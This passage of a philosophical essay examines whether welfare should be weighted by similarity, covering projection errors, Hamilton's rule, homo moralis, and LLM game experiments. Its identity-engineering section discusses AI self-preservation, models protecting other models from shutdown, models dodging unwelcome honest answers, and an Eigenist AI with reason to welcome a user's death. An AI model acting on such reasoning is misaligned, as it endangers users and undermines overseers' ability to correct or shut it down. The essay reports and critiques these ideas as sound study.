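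Culture may also make people within one society more alike. Schulz illustrates this with a computer model in which ten families settle a new area. Each family starts with a random farming method and a random scale for how intensely it values things, each drawn from 100 possibilities. The society's founding myth teaches the method and scale of the family that farms best. Families that farm well have more children. Children inherit their parents' method and scale with small random changes, and adjust both as they grow up.

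A child's scale moves toward the myth's by a fraction d(1 − b) of the gap between them. Here b is the child's attachment to what it learned at home, and d is how closely people link the lesson about feelings to the lesson about farming. Suppose the child's scale starts at 40 and the myth's is 75. If b is 0.5, the child's scale moves to 57.5 when d is 1, but only to 43.5 when d is 0.2.

The scale makes no difference to anyone's survival in this model. It spreads because people learn it from the same stories that teach them how to farm. A society ended up with scales between 70 and 80 in one run and between 25 and 35 in another. Schulz concludes that comparisons are sometimes possible within a culture and will be harder across cultures.

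Some of this convergence is built into the model, since every child in it moves toward the same myth. The model therefore shows how cultural learning could make people comparable, but it isn't evidence that this has happened. Schulz also admits that people may learn only how to express their feelings, in which case mourners at a quiet funeral might grieve as much as mourners at a loud one. He accepts too that biology may have made simple pleasures and pains more uniform than broader evaluations, so the pain of a burned hand may be comparable across cultures even if the importance of family honour isn't.

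If Schulz is right, an agent can usually best estimate the welfare of those who resemble it, and they already get the largest weights. Its estimates for other people will be less certain, but they shouldn't automatically be lower. If a foreigner's gain is equally likely to be 2 units or 18, the agent should use 10, as it would for a friend who will certainly gain 10.

### When projection goes wrong

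Projection means using one's own values or feelings as an estimate of someone else's. *Changing Places*, a psychological work on emotional perspective taking, opens with Adam Smith's claim that we can know another's feelings only by imagining "what would be our own, if we were in his case". The typical mind fallacy is the mistake of assuming that everyone's mind works like one's own. The scientist Francis Galton found an example in the nineteenth century when he asked people how clearly they could picture their breakfast table. Some reported an image almost as vivid as the real scene. Many of the scientists he asked had no such images and had assumed that talk of mental pictures was a figure of speech.

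People can also be wrong about how they would feel in someone else's position. Most people demand more money to give up something they own than they would pay to get it. In experiments on this effect, owners and buyers both overestimated how close the other side's valuation was to their own, which could reduce their earnings in a market. They made this mistake partly because they mispredicted how much they would value the item if they switched roles. So someone can misjudge another person even when the two would react identically in the same position.

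The psychologist Daniel Ames found in 2004 that people projected more of their own attitudes onto others, and relied less on stereotypes, when they felt generally similar to them. This held both when he measured how similar people already felt and when he manipulated the feeling. But a general sense of similarity can easily mislead someone about a particular matter. Two friends who share a sense of humour and a political outlook may wrongly assume that they are equally afraid of flying.

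People can also make the opposite error and assume that others differ from them more than they do. In five studies published in 2015, Matthew Jordan and colleagues found that people believe they value their own minds more than other people value theirs, and often that they value their bodies less. Someone with this bias would underestimate how bad it is for other people to lose their memories. If the loss lowers everyone's welfare by 10 units but she estimates 7 for other people, then at a weight of 0.5 she counts a stranger's loss as 3.5 instead of the 5 she would have reached by projecting her own loss onto the stranger.

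Taking another person's perspective can change the weight an agent gives that person's welfare as well as its estimate of that welfare. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* describes research in which perspective taking sometimes led people to see the other person as more like themselves, or themselves as more like the other person. An agent that weights people by how similar they seem would then give someone a higher s_ij just because it had tried to work out x_j.

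People can also understand a mind without using their own as a model. Psychologists and philosophers distinguish simulating another person from reasoning about them using general knowledge of how minds work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, has pointed out that a mind very unlike ours could model a human entirely from the outside. It could know how much pain someone was in without feeling anything similar and without caring. Similarly, a vet can learn which injuries hurt a lizard most without imagining life as a lizard. Knowing x_j accurately therefore neither requires a high s_ij nor produces one.

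### The Golden Rule and Mengzi

The Golden Rule tells people to treat others as they themselves would want to be treated, which seems to recommend projecting their own preferences onto others. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, gives the example of a party where you love cherry pie and your guest hates it. You shouldn't serve her the pie just because you would want it. You could imagine wanting what she wants, as Harsanyi recommends, but it is simpler to find out what she likes and serve that.

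Imagining yourself with her tastes also requires you to decide which of your other traits to change and to predict how the altered you would react. If the other being is very different from you, there may be no correct answer. Schwitzgebel asks what treat you would want if you were a prize-winning show poodle, and suggests finding out what such dogs tend to like instead.

The alternative is to extend the concern we already feel for people close to us, an idea he traces to Mengzi, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. Mengzi held that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion without first having to ask what they would want in the child's place.

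In one of Mengzi's dialogues, a king sees an ox on its way to a ritual sacrifice and orders his servants to spare it because he can't bear its frightened look. He tells them to use a sheep instead, although the sheep would presumably suffer as well. Mengzi argues, without accusing him of hypocrisy, that a king who can feel for an ox can also care for his people and only needs to extend his kindness to them.

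Mengzi's approach can give better estimates of welfare because it compares strangers with people we care about rather than with ourselves. A man who wants to know what a colleague's four-year-old would enjoy will learn more by thinking about his four-year-old niece than by imagining himself at that age. He may still be wrong, since his niece may have unusual tastes.

Schwitzgebel also thinks it is somewhat self-centred to always reason from what one would want for oneself. The Golden Rule can also give bad advice to people who ask for too little. A woman who never lets herself take a holiday might conclude that her father shouldn't have one either. If she starts from her wish that he could have a holiday, she may realise that she deserves one herself. Schwitzgebel knows of no direct test of which approach makes people more caring.

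### Using similarity twice

Ames's finding suggests that projection will affect an agent's estimates most for the people it weights most. Suppose a concert would be worth 10 units of welfare to Leila and 2 to her friend Sam. Leila weights Sam's welfare by how similar he seems to her, and she also projects in proportion to that similarity. If s is the perceived similarity, her estimate of his gain is

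10s + 2(1 − s)

She then multiplies this estimate by s to decide how much his gain counts.

| Perceived similarity | Her estimate of Sam's gain | What she counts it for | What it should count for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 6.72 | 1.6 |

At a similarity of 0.8, she would give up 4 units of her own welfare to buy Sam a ticket, although by her own values his pleasure is worth only 1.6 to her. In general, if the event is worth x_i to her and x_j to him, the error is

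s²(x_i − x_j)

The error is proportional to the square of similarity because similarity affects both the estimate and the weight. When similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the error grows 16-fold, from 0.32 to 5.12.

The same mistake can lead Leila to neglect Sam. If a quiet weekend is worth 2 to her and 10 to him, then at a similarity of 0.8 she estimates his gain at 3.6 and counts it as 2.88 instead of 8. Projection makes an agent give those who resemble it too much of what it likes and too little of what only they like, so it doesn't always favour them.

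Very similar people often react similarly, which makes x_i − x_j smaller and limits the error. The risk of error is greatest when two people are alike in general but differ on the matter being judged, as when only one of two close sisters enjoys music.

The table assumes that Leila judges the overall similarity correctly. If Sam's true similarity to her is 0.5 and she perceives it as 0.8, her weight is 1.6 times the correct value and her estimate of his gain is 4.2 times the correct value. Their product is therefore 6.72 times what it should be.

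Even random errors in the weight, which are harmless when an agent measures welfare independently, now cause a bias. Suppose Sam's true similarity is 0.5, but Leila perceives it as 0.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half. She then counts the concert as 3.72 on average. She would count it as 3 if she always perceived the similarity correctly, and as 1 if she also stopped projecting.

These figures also hold only if the part of Leila's estimate that she doesn't project is accurate. If she relies on a stereotype for that part, her estimate may be better or worse. At a similarity of 0.2, a stereotype that people like Sam get nothing from music would lower her estimate from 3.6 to 2, which happens to be correct.

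### Asking, watching and estimating separately

The easiest remedy is to ask the other person. If Sam says he would only mildly enjoy the concert, Leila can replace her estimate of 8.4 with something close to 2. Asking works well for finding out what people want, but less well for finding out how much they want it. Two people from cultures that rate feelings differently might both give a concert 8 out of 10 and get very different amounts of welfare from it. Some people also exaggerate, and babies and animals can't answer at all.

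Leila could also watch what Sam gives up to get things. If he would work ten hours for a train set and one hour for a concert ticket, she can infer that the train set matters far more to him. This doesn't show how his feelings compare with hers, since an hour of work may be a greater burden for him than for her.

Choices also reflect things other than welfare. Schulz notes that people sometimes choose an option because of where it is placed or because of what they did before. Adler borrows a case from Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The two never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit knowing. Parfit gets what he wanted, but the cure doesn't improve his life. If he had paid for the treatment, an observer who took the payment as a measure of his welfare would have been mistaken.

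Finally, Leila can estimate Sam's welfare before she thinks about how similar he is to her, or ask someone else to make the estimate. She doesn't have to ignore her own reaction, which is some evidence about how people respond to concerts. But she should use it only as far as it predicts Sam's reaction to this kind of event. If people's gains vary to the same extent around an average of μ, and the correlation between her gains and Sam's in such cases is ρ, then her best simple estimate is

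μ + ρ(x_i − μ)

For example, if people gain 3 units from such concerts on average and ρ is 0.1, her gain of 10 gives an estimate of 3.7 for Sam. Multiplied by the weight of 0.8, this becomes 2.96, which is more than the correct 1.6 but less than half of the 6.72 she reached by projecting in proportion to overall similarity.

She can estimate ρ from how often she and Sam, or people like them, have enjoyed the same concerts. Nobody has such a record for a human and an octopus. Even if we set aside whether experiences unlike our own have value, we would have to estimate an octopus's welfare from other evidence, such as how much food it will give up to avoid an injury.

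## Whether agents favour those who resemble them

Brothers and sisters help each other more readily than strangers do, and people often prefer the company of those who share their religion or their taste in music. Agents who weighted welfare by similarity would behave this way, but so might agents who give other people's welfare no weight. A simple game shows how. Each of two players can give up c so that the other gains b, where b is larger than c. Both do better if both help than if neither does, but each does best by refusing while the other helps.

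### Relatedness, concern and morality

The biologist William Hamilton worked out in 1964 when natural selection favours costly help between relatives. Suppose that a rare gene makes its bearers help, which costs the helper c offspring and gives the recipient b more. Let r be their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient has inherited the same gene. (In earlier sections r stood for psychological connectedness.) The gene then gains rb copies for every c it loses, so it spreads if

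rb > c

Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping relatives spreads when rb > c, where r is relatedness, b is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and c is the number the helper loses. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2 and half-siblings 1/4. If b is 3 and c is 1, a gene for helping full siblings spreads, because 1.5 is more than 1, but a gene for helping half-siblings doesn't, because 0.75 is less than 1. The rule concerns only behaviour, so an insect could follow it without caring about anyone.

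An altruist who weights the other player's welfare by s helps if sb > c, where b is the other player's gain and c is the altruist's loss from helping.

The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, describe an agent with a different motive. It partly wants the best payoff for itself and partly wants to do whatever would pay best if everyone did the same, an idea they connect with Kant's categorical imperative. Let π(d, e) be the payoff to a player who does d while the other does e. The utility of homo moralis is

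U = (1 − κ)π(d, e) + κπ(d, d)

where κ, the degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose such an agent switches from refusing to helping. Its actual payoff falls by c, whatever the other player does. In the imagined case where both act alike, its payoff rises from 0 to b − c. The total change is

−(1 − κ)c + κ(b − c) = κb − c

so it helps if κb > c.

The three conditions look the same, but only the altruist cares about the other player's welfare. Both terms in the utility of homo moralis are its own payoffs, one actual and one imagined. An observer who saw someone help a sibling with these payoffs couldn't tell which of the three explanations was correct.

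### Who meets whom

Alger and Weibull asked which preferences would last in a large population if agents with higher payoffs left more descendants or imitators. The answer depends on how often agents meet others of their own type. Let σ, the index of assortativity, be the probability that a member of a very rare new type meets another member of that type. If agents meet at random, σ is 0.

If each child takes its values from its mother or its father with equal probability, the chance that a sibling shares a child's very rare values is 1/2. Almost certainly only one parent holds those values, and the sibling takes its values from that parent half the time.

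Now suppose that everyone in the population does d, and a few newcomers do d′ instead. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and an established resident otherwise, so its average payoff is

(1 − σ)π(d′, d) + σπ(d′, d′)

This is the utility function of homo moralis, with σ in place of κ. Residents whose degree of morality equals σ have therefore chosen whatever would give a newcomer the highest payoff. If the residents have a single best choice, a newcomer who acts as they do gets the same payoff as them, and one who acts differently gets less.

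The helping game between siblings illustrates this, again with b = 3 and c = 1. If nobody helps, everyone gets 0. A rare helper always loses 1 by helping but gets 3 half the time, when its sibling also helps. It averages 0.5, so helping spreads. If everyone helps, each gets 2. A rare refuser receives help only half the time and averages 1.5, so refusal dies out.

Alger and Weibull's result assumes that nobody can see anyone else's preferences. It also separates types only by how they behave, so an altruist whose s equals σ would do as well as homo moralis in this particular game. Clavien and Chapuisat (2016), in *The evolution of utility functions and psychological altruism*, summarise the result as showing that all altruistic utility functions are unstable once homo moralis appears. That is too strong, because Alger and Weibull proved instability only for types that end up acting differently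 from homo moralis.

Assortativity isn't the same as resemblance either. Alger and Weibull give the example of business graduates who pair up as partners. In a class of 100, a teacher's new lessons on ethics influence 40 students on average, and half of all graduates choose a partner from their own class. A student with the new values then has about a 0.20 chance (39/99 × 1/2) of partnering with another student who has them, and this is the degree of morality that should last. If graduates can tell who comes from which class, the degree of morality should be about 0.39 towards classmates and 0 towards everyone else.

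Alger and Weibull infer that people will behave more morally towards those who share their language, religion or profession. This gives some evolutionary support to the idea that agents favour those who resemble them. But a shared language matters in the model only because new values tend to spread among people who speak it, so a stranger from another group would be treated no better for having the same mind.

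People who live among others like themselves may also become their rivals. *Evolution of preferences in structured populations* (Alger, Weibull and Lehmann, 2019) models small groups with limited migration, where neighbours often share a recent ancestor but also compete for local resources. The preferences that last in this model can combine self-interest, a concern for what would happen if others acted the same way, and a direct weight on neighbours' payoffs. Under some conditions that weight is positive when war between groups is likely and negative when it is unlikely, so evolution can favour spite towards the people to whom one is most closely related.

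### Where the three come apart

In other games, relatedness, altruism and morality can lead to different actions. Suppose that b is 3, c is 2, and each player gets a bonus of 2 if both help. Let r, s and κ all be 1/2.

| Agent | Change in utility from helping a refuser | Change in utility from helping a helper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altruist | −2 + 1/2 × 3 = −0.5 | −2 + 2 + 1/2 × (3 + 2) = 2.5 |
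| Homo moralis | −2 + 1/2 × (3 + 2) = 0.5 | −2 + 2 + 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 |

Two altruists may get stuck, each refusing to help because the other refuses. Homo moralis helps in either case. A gene for helping can spread among siblings, even though Hamilton's rule, applied to b and c alone, predicts that it can't (1.5 is less than 2). A rare helper among refusers loses 2 half the time and earns 3 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The rule gives the right answer if we count the bonus as part of the benefit, because a rare helper gets both from the same partner.

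Moral agents can also leave others worse off than selfish agents would. Alger and Weibull analyse a game that we can picture as two people in a boat, where one has to steer and the other has to row. The one who steers gets 2 and the one who rows gets 1, but if both choose the same job they go nowhere and get 0. In a country where everyone steers, a selfish visitor will row, because 1 is better than 0, and so will a complete altruist. A visitor with a κ of 1 follows the rule that would be best if both people followed it. If both steer with probability q, each expects 3q(1 − q), which is highest when q is 1/2, so this visitor tosses a coin. The local then gets 2 only half the time, instead of every time with the selfish visitor.

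### Cooperation without caring

Agents can also favour those who resemble them because the resemblance affects what the others will do. Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, studied a version of the helping game in which two people each write a policy, such as a computer program, to play for them. Before acting, each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are. Each player gets 3 if both policies cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, its player gets 0 and the other player gets 4.

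Suppose each policy cooperates whenever the number is at or below some threshold. The number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise, distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If one player tries to cheat by lowering their threshold to 0.9, the gap becomes 0.1, so their policy cooperates 80 percent of the time and the other's 90 percent. The cheating player gains 0.2 by helping less but loses 0.3 because the other policy also helps less, so their average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. Neither player gains by changing their threshold, so the pair is an equilibrium, even if both players are complete egoists.

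Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, in general, an outcome of such a game can be an equilibrium under some measure of difference exactly when it gives each player at least their minimax payoff, which is the most they can secure when the other player tries to minimize it. A signal with only two values is enough. Each policy plays its agreed part if the signal shows a match, and otherwise punishes the other player.

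The theorem also allows unfair outcomes, because it puts few limits on what counts as a difference. With a benefit of 2 instead of 3, one policy could always cooperate while the other cooperates only two-thirds of the time. A further theorem rules this out for games like the one above, if the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for exact copies and gives little information when policies are very different. The best equilibrium then gives both players equal payoffs, since a player who was getting less could copy the other's policy.

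The researchers then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. In the harder version of the game, full cooperation gave each player a payoff of −1 and full refusal gave −5, and two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. None of the 26 pairs that started from random settings learned to cooperate, and their average payoff was about −5.26. The researchers trained another 28 pairs in advance to do well against exact copies of themselves and against random opponents. Of these, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. Much of this cooperation came from the advance training, and the networks lost some of it afterwards.

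Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, ran a similar test on nine language models. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent, and asked it to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same conflict as the helping game. Six models never cooperated at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a similarity of 80 percent, but never at higher scores. GPT-4o chose almost at random throughout. Each figure comes from only ten trials.

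The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs. As the score rose, more models reasoned that a similar player would probably choose as they did, but few showed concern for the total welfare of both players. This evidence is limited because another language model categorised the reasons, and written reasoning may not reveal what causes a choice. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that the models cared more about players who resembled them.

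Kundu and colleagues model this reasoning with a probability p that the other player will follow a change in one's own choice. Starting from mutual refusal, a player who switches to helping loses c and expects to gain pb, so helping is worthwhile if pb > c. In a two-player game, this is the same calculation that homo moralis makes, except that p, a belief about the other player, replaces κ, a moral attitude. When b is 3 and c is 1, helping is worthwhile if p is above 1/3. The superrational egoists discussed earlier needed a probability above 2/3, because they assumed that a partner who didn't match them would do the opposite. In the reasoning of most of the language models, such a partner would refuse.

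The models were easily misled about similarity. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and models that read another model's reasoning themselves consistently judged it very similar to their own.

### What people give to those like them

In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. The person dividing it can expect nothing in return, so a selfish player should keep everything. In *Do We Prefer People Who Are Similar to Us?*, Ben-Ner and Kramer (2006) report such an experiment with 220 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. The students imagined having $10 and decided how much of it to give to each of 91 imaginary people described by a single trait, such as being Protestant or supporting a rival team. The researchers sorted the traits into 13 categories and compared gifts to people who shared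 the student's trait with gifts to people who didn't.

Students gave more on average to the similar person in every category except gender, where they gave 14 cents less. The gap was largest for family, at $2.93. In a statistical analysis that allowed for each student's general generosity, the gap was again largest for family, followed by sports team loyalty and political views, although the order of those last two could easily be due to chance. The differences for gender and social and economic status were not statistically significant.

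The gap for family reflects more than resemblance. The researchers grouped relatives with people who "looked like" the student and compared them all with a stranger, but students know their own relatives and expect to see them again. The results for teams and politics are better evidence that resemblance matters, because students knew nothing else about those imaginary people. But students who read a long list of people, each described by a single trait, may pay more attention to that trait than they would in ordinary life. The money was also imaginary, though the researchers cite earlier work in which students gave essentially the same amounts of real money.

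The same students said whom they would like to work with, commute with or share an office with. Shared taste in music mattered much more for sharing an office than for working on a project critical to their careers. Someone who has to listen to an officemate's radio all day has a selfish reason to prefer a colleague with similar taste, so these answers are weaker evidence of concern than the gifts.

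The gifts are also hard to turn into weights. If $10 hardly changes how much either person values another dollar, then someone who puts a weight below 1 on an equally well-off person should keep it all, and someone who puts a weight above 1 should give it all away. Students who give $3 may instead be following a norm of fairness that they apply more strictly to relatives. If welfare is the logarithm of each person's share of the $10, an altruist with a weight of 1/2 would give $3.33. But homo moralis with a κ of 1/2 would give the same amount if chance had decided who got the money, because it would consider how it would fare in the other role.

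People may also favour those who resemble them for having a quality they value in anyone. Clavien and Chapuisat describe a utility function, devised by the economist David Levine, in which the weight one person gives another depends on both people's altruism. In one version, the weight is the average of their altruism levels. If two generous people have an altruism of 0.8 and two selfish people have 0, the generous pair weight each other at 0.8 and the selfish pair at 0. A generous person and a selfish one weight each other at 0.4. An experimenter who studied only the generous people would think they favoured people like themselves, but the selfish people in this example also give more weight to the generous.

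### Identity engineering

Hendrycks hopes to use this kind of partiality to make AI safer. He argues that rules and confinement will stop working once an AI becomes more capable than the people controlling it. He proposes "identity engineering", in which an AI builds up a long private history with particular people, including shared projects and memories that exist nowhere else. Under Eigenism, which weights welfare by shared identity-making information, the AI would then count those people's welfare as partly its own. His model is the parent who gives up sleep and money for an infant who cannot force anyone to do so.

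He concludes that personalisation and privacy make AI safer. A single model that serves hundreds of millions of people in the same way would have almost no connection to any of them. If a company used everyone's private conversations to train that model, the history each person shares with it would no longer be unique to the two of them.

The proposal assumes that an AI cares whether its own pattern continues, apart from the tasks it has to finish, that this concern extends to the welfare of people who carry part of that pattern, and that the AI acts on this concern in real situations. Hendrycks argues that a system indifferent to being shut down would be bad at pursuing any lasting goal, and he predicts that highly capable AIs will come to care about welfare in proportion to connectedness. His argument supports self-preservation much better than concern for people. An AI may need to keep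 running to complete a long project, but that doesn't give it a reason to care whether a user who remembers the project is happy.

The redundancy penalty creates a further problem, even for an AI that follows Eigenism perfectly, because survivors take over the credit of anyone who dies. Suppose an AI's pattern has 100 bits, and 20 of them are a private history it shares with one user. The AI then gives itself a weight of 0.9 and the user a weight of 0.1. If the AI has 10 units of welfare and the user has 5, the user's death raises the weighted sum from 9.5 to 10, so the AI has a reason to welcome it. The user is safer if they remember things the AI has forgotten, or if the AI weights people by raw overlap. With raw overlap, the user's weight is 0.2, and their death lowers the sum from 11 to 10.

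Evidence that AI systems care about their own continuation is mixed. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight language models choices that carried penalties for the models themselves, such as shutdown, deletion or the loss of computing power. They tested six kinds of penalty, for 48 combinations of model and penalty. They detected no trade-off in 26 of these and found meaningfully coherent preferences in only 5.

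Newer models may have more definite preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes experiments in which 20 language models chose between tasks and then had to do the ones they chose. The models avoided tedious work, preferred leisure, and steered away from questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences, and the training objectives didn't explain many of them. This somewhat supports Hendrycks's expectation that capable AIs will have preferences nobody designed, though preferring an easy task is very different from caring about a person.

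Coherent preferences may also have little influence on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven language models to choose between outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities or religions. The choices were consistent enough for a fitted ranking to predict new ones with 94 percent accuracy. The researchers then asked the models to write essays and other texts, promising that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the text won a competition. If the rankings reflected real motives, the models should have written better when the prize was an outcome they had ranked highly.

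The models didn't write better texts when the prize was more desirable. Judges who couldn't see the prizes preferred the text written for the more desirable one in 51.2 percent of decided comparisons, no better than chance. When the researchers urged the models to do their best, the judges preferred the result 77 percent of the time, so the models had been able to improve. The models also wrote worse texts when the prize was harmful. Perhaps they didn't believe in the sponsor, or perhaps the quality of an essay is a poor test of what an AI would do to protect someone. But an AI that ranks a user's welfare highly when asked might not act accordingly.

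A similar gap appears in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the outcomes of models' choices in games with predictions based on preferences the models had expressed earlier. The models consistently earned more for themselves than predicted.

Hendrycks also cites research in which AI models acted to protect other models from shutdown. None of these experiments tested whether an AI that had a long private history with one person would make a sacrifice for them. To test identity engineering, researchers would also have to compare that AI with one that had equally good records of the person's life but no history with them. Otherwise the AI might help more only because it knew what the person needed.

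### From an evolved tendency to a moral weight

Even if evolution has made us favour those who resemble us, that doesn't show that their welfare should count for more. In Alger and Weibull's model, the degree of morality that lasts depends on who meets whom. If people began to meet partners only at random, σ would fall to 0 and selfishness would become stable, but other people's pain would matter as much as before. Similarly, peace between groups can favour spite towards one's neighbours, but that doesn't mean the neighbours deserve it.

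An evolutionary explanation doesn't discredit a tendency either. Clavien and Chapuisat conclude that people can care about others for those others' sake, and that this concern evolved because people mostly directed it at those who contributed to their survival and reproduction, such as children, romantic partners and long-term reciprocators. A mother can learn this and still love her child for the child's sake, because the spread of genes explains how people came to love their children but isn't her reason for loving hers. If it were, parents would have less reason to care about an adopted child, which few adoptive parents would accept.

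## Whether resemblance is a reason to care

People may tend to favour those who resemble them without having any good reason to. A defender of similarity weighting has to show that likeness itself makes someone's welfare count for more. One argument for this begins with an artificial agent whose only goal is to make paperclips.

### The satisfied paperclip maximiser

*Morally valuable post-human futures?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how we should value "post-humans", beings that might replace humans as the world's main agents. Some people who try to do as much good as possible look forward to such a future, and imagine turning whole galaxies into computers that run happy minds. The author doubts that we could tell whether beings so unlike us were happy. If a being were happy whenever it got what its reward function specified, a paperclip maximiser would be happy in a universe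 full of paperclips, and we would have to call that universe wonderful. By the same standard, an electrical switch with positions labelled "pleasure" and "pain" would enjoy itself whenever someone flipped it to "pleasure".

The author's solution is to start from human experience and value the experiences of animals and other beings to the extent that they resemble it. The maximiser then counts for nothing, and so do many possible post-humans. The author still wants humanity to survive for the sake of future human generations, but finds the case for reducing existential risk less overwhelming than before.

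The paperclip example shows that reaching a goal isn't enough to give a being welfare that matters. But we can dismiss the maximiser without appealing to resemblance. If it feels nothing, its welfare, x, is 0, so the weight we give that welfare makes no difference. To support resemblance as a moral weight, the example would need a maximiser that feels joy at each new paperclip, and many people would be much less sure that its joy counts for nothing.

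In a more speculative part of the essay, the author suggests defining consciousness as similarity to one's own mind. The author doubts that evidence can settle why physical processes come with experience, and asks instead what people mean by "conscious". Definitions based on complexity or integration might count corporations as conscious, which few people would accept. The author chooses similarity because most people are sure that humans are conscious, think animals are less conscious the less they resemble us, and would call a computer conscious only if it worked like a human mind.

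This definition makes a person's consciousness depend on who is judging it. Suppose Asha's and Ben's minds are 90 percent alike. By Asha's definition, she is fully conscious and Ben is 90 percent conscious, while by Ben's definition the reverse is true. If consciousness is a fact about a person, the two definitions can't both be right. The author argues that "What is it like to be a bat?" really means "What is it like for me to be a bat?" But Thomas Nagel, whose 1974 paper made the question famous, explicitly wanted to know what it is like for the bat.

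"Similarity-Weighted Utility" acknowledges that its definition leads to some moral egotism and implies that someone in sub-Saharan Africa is less conscious than the author's fellow Americans. The author is very reluctant to accept this, but argues that most humans are so alike that the egotism would have negligible effects. The author adds that conscious corporations would be harder to accept, and that common sense already allows slight egotism and a strong preference for kin.

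The appeal to kin conflicts with the claim that differences between human minds are negligible. If a stranger's mind is 98 percent like mine and my sister's is 99 percent, her welfare counts for only about 1 percent more than the stranger's. Most people favor a sister far more than that. A scale steep enough to explain this preference could also give much less weight to people on other continents.

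The essay also shifts between two standards of comparison. The author first compares other beings with humans in general, and later with the author's own current self. By the later standard, a middle-aged Republican farmer called Mike is less "me" than the author's self of five years ago, and Mike's chicken is far less "me" than Mike. The weights differ from person to person only if each person compares others with their own mind. If everyone compared a bat with a typical human, everyone would give it the same weight, and the theory would be partial to humans but not to oneself.

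### A species without humour, and one without pain

In the comments, a reader asked the author to imagine that humans had no sense of humour and that someone then invented it. Many people would see no value in the new feeling, just as aliens who lacked it would see none in ours. The reader thought both groups would be wrong, and concluded that judging experiences by their likeness to one's own leads to mistakes.

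The author replied that humour happens to be valuable to humans and that a world where it had no value would be acceptable. Aliens who dismissed our experiences would disagree with the author's values, but nobody could show they were objectively wrong. The reader then asked whether the author would say the same about aliens who had no experience like pain and so saw nothing bad in what humans feel under torture.

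Humour is the easier case for the author, because a species without it might have other pleasures. Even in the torture case, the author can consistently say that the aliens make no mistake and that humans should simply oppose them. But people who deny that there are objective moral facts can still ask whether they want others to follow their own rule. Aliens who follow the rule "value experiences by their likeness to your own" would ignore our screams. If we hope they would learn how bad torture is for us and stop, we want them to follow a different rule.

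A few people have never been able to feel pain. To have a reason to relieve a friend's toothache, such a person only needs to know that it is bad for her. If they weighted each kind of experience by its likeness to their own, they would have less reason to relieve her toothache than her boredom.

The author concedes that some states could be better than ours in degree, as a purer form of heroin might be. But a pleasure ten times as strong as any human pleasure is unlike ours in strength. If its strength makes it more valuable, then only differences in kind reduce an experience's value, and the author needs a reason why differences in degree don't.

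### Evidence of welfare and the weight of welfare

The reader agreed that likeness to humans is a useful guide. We have good evidence that a rat enjoys electrical stimulation of certain parts of its brain, because the chemistry seems to match that of a happy human and the rat acts to get more. But the reader rejected the assumption that experiences are valuable only to the extent that they resemble ours.

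New evidence reveals the difference between these two positions. Suppose a crab's likeness to us suggests a 30 percent chance that it feels pain, and that if it does, boiling it causes a loss of 10 units of welfare. Someone who uses likeness only as evidence counts an expected loss of 3 units. If researchers later prove that crabs feel pain, she counts the full 10, and the crab's likeness to us no longer matters. Someone who also uses 0.3 as a similarity weight counts 0.9 before the discovery and only 3 afterwards, because he still applies the weight when the pain is certain.

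Many intuitions that seem to favour similarity weighting may only support using likeness as evidence of morally relevant traits. People care less about beetles than about dogs, for example, but they are also less sure that beetles feel anything. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* removes this doubt by describing two alien species that have the same capacity for pleasure and pain, the same knowledge, and the same level of every other trait that might seem morally relevant, but one has a brain more like ours. Eigenism implies that we should care significantly more about that species, and it is hard to see why we should.

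The prospect of AIs replacing humans might seem to better support the view that resemblance is a reason to care. AI Frontiers describes AIs that turn resources into happiness so efficiently that a utilitarian would give them everything. It also describes a compromise, from a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which such beings receive 99.99 percent of resources and humans receive the rest. In these scenarios the AIs really are happy, so doubts about their welfare can't explain why replacement seems appalling.

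But their difference from us may not explain it either. Suppose someone proposed to kill everyone alive and replace them with slightly happier humans who were just as much like us. That would also be appalling, and the obvious explanation is that the people alive now have a claim not to be killed.

Similarity weighting can even favour replacement. Hendrycks's critic imagines replacing everyone on Earth with people who are very similar to you, each in a different way. Suppose that you weight people by raw overlap, the share of your pattern they hold. If strangers' overlap rises from 0.01 to 0.5 while their welfare falls from 10 units to 5, each stranger counts for 2.5 instead of 0.1. (In Hendrycks's main formula the weights always add up to 1, so the result would depend on whether the newcomers were better off than the people whose weight they took.)

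### Traits that seem not to matter

The critic's simplest counterexample involves two people who are identical except that one shares your favourite colour because of a similar mental process. Under Eigenism, you have more reason to care about that person. Hendrycks could reply, as he does about race, that such a common trait adds too little for us to detect by intuition.

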